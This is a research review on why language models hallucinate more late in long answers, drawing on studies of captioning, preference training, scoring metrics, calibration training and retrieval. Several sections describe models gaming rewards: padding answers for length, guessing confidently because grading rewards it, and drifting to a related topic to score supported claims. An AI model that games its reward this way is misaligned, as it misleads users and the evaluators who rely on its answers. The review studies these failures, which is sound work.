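A model with nothing left to describe could end its answer. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) found that LLaVA-1.5 is more likely to stop when less remains to be described. The paper measured the probability of the end-of-answer token while changing either the image or the text visible to the model. The probability rose when noise obscured the image, and fell when a second image was added or when the first 30 tokens of the model's own description were hidden.

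Training seems to weaken this tendency. Training captions often include details too small for the model to make out, and when a caption continues past the point where the model is inclined to stop, the model learns to go on. Yue and colleagues argue that it then writes past the limit of what it can see. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, deliberately made three models less inclined to stop. The descriptions became longer and gained relevant details, but the models also invented content at a higher rate.

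### Asking newer models about the objects they mention

In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) measured error rates in image descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 and three Qwen models, the newest of which was Qwen3.5-9B. The share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from about 3–8% in the first third of the description to 21–41% in the last.

Wang and Lai also asked each model about every object separately, showing it only the image and a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" They set a single confidence threshold for all positions that would reject 35% of all the objects mentioned. The share of real objects that fell below this threshold rose from 5–18% in the first fifth of the descriptions to 30–50% in the last fifth.

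This result bears more directly than most on the second premise of facts exhaustion, that more reliable facts tend to come first. The models were less sure of objects mentioned late in a description, even when those objects were in the image. The question left out the description, so the description's length and errors could not have lowered their confidence. The result doesn't show that confidence determines the order, because descriptions conventionally start with the main subject, which is usually large and easy to see, and move on to small things in the background.

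When asked the same questions about objects they had invented, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B denied that 44–62% of them were present. The models could tell from the image that these objects weren't there, so a lack of visual information can't explain why they mentioned them. To check whether the text already written had misled the models, Wang and Lai repeated the questions with the description so far included. Only 14–24% of the denials changed to "yes". They conclude that the written text is not the main cause, though they add that this is an observation and that including the description also changed the format of the conversation.

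The remaining difference is between judging and writing. A model answering a question about a dog only has to consider the dog, while a model adding to a description has to produce something plausible to say next. Facts exhaustion explains the second situation better than its rivals do, but it can't rely on ignorance alone, because a model may write things it would reject if asked about them.

### Vague endings

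Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, found that false details don't always keep increasing until the end of a description. They compared long descriptions by six models with detailed human descriptions of the same 198 images. A sentence counted as supported if it matched any claim in the human description, contradicted if it matched none but conflicted with at least one, and generic if it did neither. The table shows averages across the six models, with the contradicted shares derived from the other published figures.

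| Part of the description | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Middle two quarters | not given | 47% | not given |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Contradictions peaked in the middle, where the models were adding fine details. In three of the six models, including LLaVA-1.5, the last quarter contained slightly fewer contradictions than the first. Generic text, such as a remark about a calm and pleasant atmosphere, became more common towards the end.

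The conflict with Wang and Lai comes partly from how Hu and colleagues label sentences. They check each sentence against a human description rather than the image, so they label a sentence generic if it adds an invented object that the description neither mentions nor rules out. Some of the increase in generic text could therefore be invented objects, and some could be true details that the human writer left out. But much of it is probably padding, like GPT-4o's sentence about Kakru's commitment to justice and fairness, and that would explain why contradictions don't keep increasing.

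### From photographs to biographies

The results differ on how much of this applies to answers from stored knowledge. Late errors can occur in summaries even when the model has plenty of facts, and the same may be true of biographies. Some of the late decline in ordinary biographies' accuracy could come from the general praise at the end and have little to do with what the model knows.

The drift towards the model's own words seems to matter less in biographies of ordinary length, since GPT-4o's account of a person's career was about as accurate after 400 words on their early life as after 100. The drift could matter more in summaries of 800 words or more.

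The image experiments are closer to facts exhaustion in design, but a photograph is an extreme case. It may contain ten objects that a model can recognise, and once the model has named them, any other object it names is likely to be wrong. A photograph is therefore more like the list questions than a biography. Late errors can also have purely visual causes, such as an object too small to make out. The models in the cropping experiment were already old when Zheng and colleagues published it. Wang and Lai's newer models show the same rise in errors, but they are small, and nobody seems to have repeated the cropping or the two-sentence test on a leading model from 2026.

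## What happens when a model may stop, leave claims out or look facts up

The third premise of the facts-exhaustion argument is that something makes a model write a longer answer than its reliable facts can fill. If so, a model that may leave out doubtful claims should become more accurate but cover somewhat less, and a model that can look facts up should lose less accuracy as its answers get longer.

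If these methods reduce errors, that wouldn't prove that facts exhaustion caused the errors, because a filter that removes false claims raises precision whatever made them false. Results help test facts exhaustion only if error propagation and the long-context explanation don't also predict them, and there are few such results.

### Where the pressure to write more comes from

Some of the pressure to write at length comes from users, as when Zhao and colleagues asked for 500 words. More of it probably comes from preference training, in which people or other models choose between pairs of answers and a chatbot learns to write the kind they choose. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are chosen disproportionately often. Singhal, Xu and Goyal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that models in such training earned higher rewards largely by writing more, and that a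 reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report that this common form of preference training (DPO) doubled the average length of answers, although the training data favoured longer ones only slightly.

Automated raters no longer all prefer length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so that a fair judge would call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. (With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts, so Claude may simply be neutral.)

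The reward models that score answers during training also differ in how they treat length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them and found that an older one favoured long answers while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the older bias. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Training may therefore push newer language models more towards sounding certain than towards writing at length.

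### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues trace the same pressure to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a wild guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score such a reply below an answer that contains hallucinations. The 2026 version of their paper, in *Nature*, takes its title from this argument.

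Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and with a target of 90% it costs nine. (The preprint gives a cost of two points for a target of 75%, but the formula gives three.)

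This explains the fourth premise, that a model guesses when it runs out of facts, better than it explains the third. Most of the ten tests require one short answer or a working piece of code, so they reward guessing but not length. To fit biographies into their theory, Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. Such all-or-nothing grading would encourage brevity. If each claim independently had a 97% chance of being true, a five-claim biography would be free of errors 86% of the time and a twenty-claim one only 54%.

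### Preference training and the precision of the added claims

If preference training pushes a model past its reliable facts, the claims it adds should be wrong more often than the ones it made before. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) report the counts needed to check this. They started with a version of Llama 2 70B that had learned from human-written answers and trained it further, with DPO, to follow instructions well. Its biographies became 22% longer, and its answers to two sets of general factual questions became 64% and 69% longer. The last column of the table is not in the paper and assumes that the longer answers kept the claims in the shorter ones.

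| Questions | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average precision | Implied precision of the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% | 30% |
| AlpacaFact | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% | 53% |
| FAVA | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% | 87% |

Only the biographies match what facts exhaustion predicts, with seven in ten of the added claims unsupported. On AlpacaFact, precision rose as answers lengthened. The FAVA results were mixed, as the average precision of an answer fell but the share of supported claims across all the answers rose from 45% to 51%. Preference training changes much more than length, so none of these rows isolates the effect of length, but they show that longer answers needn't be less accurate.

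In a pilot experiment that applied the pressure more directly, the same team gave Llama 2 7B relevant documents and had it write biographies, which were more accurate than the ones it wrote from memory. They then trained the model, without the documents, to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote from memory. The resulting model made 34.9 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 23.7 for a version trained only to imitate the more accurate biographies. It also made slightly fewer supported claims, 12.7 compared with 13.5. The model had learned to write as if it had the documents, and it made up claims to do so.

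That result is hard to attribute to the length of the preceding text, because the biographies grew by only about ten claims. Error propagation may have caused some of the extra errors, but something else had to produce the first ones. Facts exhaustion would explain those as the result of training the model to give more detail than it knew.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues trained the model on its own answers to factual questions and added preference pairs chosen for accuracy. Its biographies then averaged 25.9 supported and 28.5 unsupported claims, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 after ordinary preference training. In the paper's examples, the ordinary version wrote a detailed and often false biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, while the new version wrote a shorter one. The new version still wrote at length, and mostly correctly, about the much better-known Ji Sung. This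 is roughly how a model would behave if it wrote only as much as it knew.

### When another claim raises the score

Whether a remedy looks successful depends on how much its evaluators value coverage. Suppose one answer has 20 claims, 18 of them supported, and a longer one has 50 claims, 40 of them supported. Wei and colleagues' F1@K, which combines precision and coverage, ranks the shorter answer higher only when K, the number of supported claims a reader wants, is small.

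| Answer | Precision | Coverage at K = 20 | F1@20 | Coverage at K = 40 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 supported | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 40 of 50 supported | 80% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A reader who wants 20 facts should slightly prefer the short answer, and one who wants 40 should strongly prefer the long one. The long answer contains ten unsupported claims, compared with two in the short one. If the long answer includes everything in the short one, 22 of the 30 claims it adds (73%) are supported.

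F1@K is also surprisingly tolerant of guesses. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (n + K),

where S is the number of supported claims and n is the total. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is greater than S/(n + K), which is half the current score. For the short answer with K = 40, that is 30%. A model trained to maximise F1@40 would therefore do well to add details that are more likely false than true. Once the answer has K supported claims, extra claims help only if they are more reliable than the answer's average.

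Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets would be stricter if graders applied them to each claim. With a target of 50%, each error loses one point, so the short answer scores 18 − 2 = 16 and the long one 40 − 10 = 30. At 75%, each error loses three points, and they score 12 and 10. The long answer scores higher whenever the target is below 73%, the share of the added claims that are correct.

### Leaving out doubtful claims

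*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of what happens when a model may leave claims out. It introduces Calibration-Aware Generation, a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Ordinarily, a guess made during reasoning goes straight into the answer. The method trains the model to sort its guesses before it answers.

To create each training example, a model first reasons about a question and answers it as usual. VeriScore, which checks claims against search results, then splits each reasoning step into claims and calculates the share that are supported. Steps above a set threshold are labelled "reliable", and those below it "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only facts from the reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised precision from 68% to 80%. The model is then trained on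 about 5,000 such examples to write out its reasoning, label each step after writing it, and base its answer on the steps it has labelled reliable. After training, it can do this without a search engine or GPT-5.

Luo and colleagues tested five open models on five sets of questions, including biographies. The table gives the averages after this training.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
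|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1% | 64.1% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |

The Qwen3 models behaved as facts exhaustion predicts, gaining about ten points of precision and losing one to six points of coverage. A second round of training, in which the two smaller models learned from the 14-billion-parameter one, recovered more than half of the lost coverage at about the same precision. The Llama models gained coverage. Filtering out claims cannot do that alone, so training must also have changed which facts they stated.

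Answers from the three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter. Luo and colleagues don't publish the number of claims, but we can estimate the change roughly from precision and coverage. For biographies by Qwen3 8B, precision rose from 31% to 46% while coverage fell from 65% to 58%. If coverage is proportional to the number of supported claims, the model dropped about 40% of its claims, including roughly half of the unsupported ones and a tenth of the supported ones. It probably dropped more supported claims than that, because coverage counts them only up to K and so misses any losses above that number.

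Error propagation and the long-context explanation also predict higher precision here, since the answers contain fewer errors and less text. But the reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13% and still includes the doubtful steps, so the model begins its answer after nearly as much text, including much of the same false material. This counts mildly against both explanations, though the labels may teach the model to disregard that material, which an ordinary model isn't trained to do.

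Luo and colleagues also changed the labels by hand before the model wrote its answer. Relabelling unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter. After this training, the length of an answer therefore depends on the model's estimate of how much it knows, whereas GPT-5 wrote almost as many claims about obscure rivers as about famous ones. A proper test would check where the deleted claims appeared in the original answers. If facts exhaustion is right, most should come from the later parts, and Luo and colleagues' data would show whether they do.

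Refusing whole questions is a much cruder remedy, because a model that refuses a question about a minor judge over one doubtful date also leaves out everything it would have got right about him. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B to abstain from questions it was likely to get wrong, its average coverage fell from 80% to 47% and its precision fell by 15 points. The drop in precision is probably an artefact of the scoring, which seems to give refusals zero, much like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

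The threshold matters less than one might expect. Luo and colleagues tried thresholds from 20% to 60% for the share of a step's claims that needed support, and got the best combined scores at 40% to 50%. At 40%, a step could count as "reliable" even if most of its claims were false. Such low thresholds are unsurprising with F1@K, which penalizes wrong guesses only lightly. Someone who cared more about errors would set the threshold higher.

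### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

A model trained only to avoid errors tends to write less, so some researchers also reward coverage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, based their rewards on what the model could already say. They had Qwen2.5 14B answer each training question eight times, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the supported ones. They then rewarded the model for including facts from the checklist and getting them right. They also trained a small model on the checked claims to estimate whether a new claim was true, and used its estimates as a second reward.

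On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, the results were as follows.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.66 | 43.5% |
| Checklist only | 0.68 | 42.4% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.37 | 72.4% |
| Both | 0.68 | 55.2% |

The middle two rows show the familiar trade-off between precision and coverage, though the checklist's effect is small. In the last row, training aimed to draw out facts that the model could already state, yet precision rose by 12 points with no loss of coverage. Limited knowledge therefore can't have been the only reason for the original model's lower precision.

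Results for the chatbot version of the same model make this clearer. On LongFact, a set of open-ended questions, the training raised its coverage from 0.41 to 0.69 and its precision from 78.8% to 80.8%. By the same rough method as before, about 84% of the added claims had support, compared with 78.8% of the chatbot's original claims. Before the training, then, the chatbot stopped well before it ran out of things it knew, even though about a fifth of its claims were wrong.

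This finding counts against the strong form of the second premise, that a model states its most reliable facts first. If it did, the longer answers should have added worse claims, but they added slightly better ones. The training probably also taught the model to recognise its weaker claims and replace them, but that would mean the original model wasn't ordering its facts by reliability very well. The weaker form of the premise, that early facts are merely the common ones, is easier to reconcile with the finding.

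The long-context explanation doesn't fit the result any better, because the answers became both longer and more accurate. Error propagation could fit if more accurate opening claims prevented later errors, but Li and colleagues don't report accuracy by position in the answer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used search results to check claims during training. Their reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T was

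F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0].

The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance, with λ and μ setting their weights. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less to the reward than the one before. The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the results over six sets of questions.

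| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

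In the third row, the model made 63% more supported claims than before and less than half as many unsupported ones. This would count against facts exhaustion if the extra claims had answered the question, but Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with it. A judge (GPT-4o) preferred these answers to the original model's only 37% of the time. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

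That answer looks like a model running out of facts about its subject. Given a penalty for false claims and a reward for true ones, it moved to a related topic on which it could still make many claims. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with one topic or two followed the same logic, but the experimenters chose the new topic. F1@K would also have rewarded the Wildes answer, because it counts any supported claim towards K. This is a reason for some caution about Li and colleagues' gains, although judges preferred their chatbot's new LongFact answers in 98% of comparisons.

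The gains are smaller but still considerable when the reward includes relevance. The version that Chen and colleagues recommend, in the fourth row, has 23% more supported claims than the original and half as many unsupported ones. Automatic checkers and judges produced all of these figures, and nobody verified the answers by hand.

### Looking facts up

A model with access to documents doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. In the usual arrangement, called retrieval, a program searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. If facts exhaustion is correct, retrieval should help most on the topics the model learned least about, and it should make precision fall more slowly as answers get longer.

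The first prediction does fairly well. Luo and colleagues compared the same models with and without retrieved evidence, using F1@K (here out of 100).

| Model | Biographies, memory only | Biographies, with retrieval | FAVA, memory only | FAVA, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 39.9 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 43.5 | 87.6 | 70.7 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2 | 81.3 | 64.6 | 69.0 |

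Retrieval roughly doubled the Qwen3 models' biography scores but added only 2 to 11 points on FAVA, where all three models had started much higher. Biographies may also be easier to look up than answers to mixed questions, so what the models already knew may not explain the whole difference. Filtering out doubtful claims helped less once the models had evidence. For biographies by Qwen3 14B, it added 11 points without retrieval and 2 with it. Retrieval may have already replaced most of the guesses, although a model that scores 88 also has little room to improve.

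These gains can't come from a shorter context, because retrieval adds text before the answer. Error propagation is harder to exclude, because documents prevent early errors, which would in turn reduce later ones.

Only the second prediction would distinguish between the explanations, and there is little evidence on it. Luo and colleagues don't divide their results by answer length. In Tu and colleagues' biographies, Wikipedia passages lowered the error rate but didn't clearly reduce how much it rose with length. The obvious test would be to repeat Zhao and colleagues' biographies, at all five lengths, with a search tool that the model could use whenever it needed another fact. Even then, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary grading would still reward the model for guessing when its search found nothing.

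### When leaving things out does harm

Pressure to be brief can also lead to errors. Fein and colleagues gave reward models school maths problems with a wrong solution of about 184 words and a correct one, either concise (171 words) or padded to 477. Several newer reward models identified the correct solution less often when it was padded, and sometimes gave the shorter, wrong one a higher score. A chatbot trained on these scores could learn to favour short answers over correct ones. The experiment concerned training rather than requests for short answers, but skipping the working can also cause mistakes, as it did when GPT-4 answered the questions about primes, senators and flights before reasoning about them.

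Leaving out a doubtful claim does the most damage when it is the one the reader wanted. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a model delete the most important piece of information from each answer to 6,733 questions. For example, an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to no longer mentioned the Apache. FActScore's precision hardly changed, even though the edited answers to open-ended questions had lost about a third of their claims. A coverage score that counts every claim equally is nearly as insensitive to such a loss. Removing every uncertain date from a biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru would improve its precision, but the biography would then be no use to someone who had asked when he became Chief Justice.
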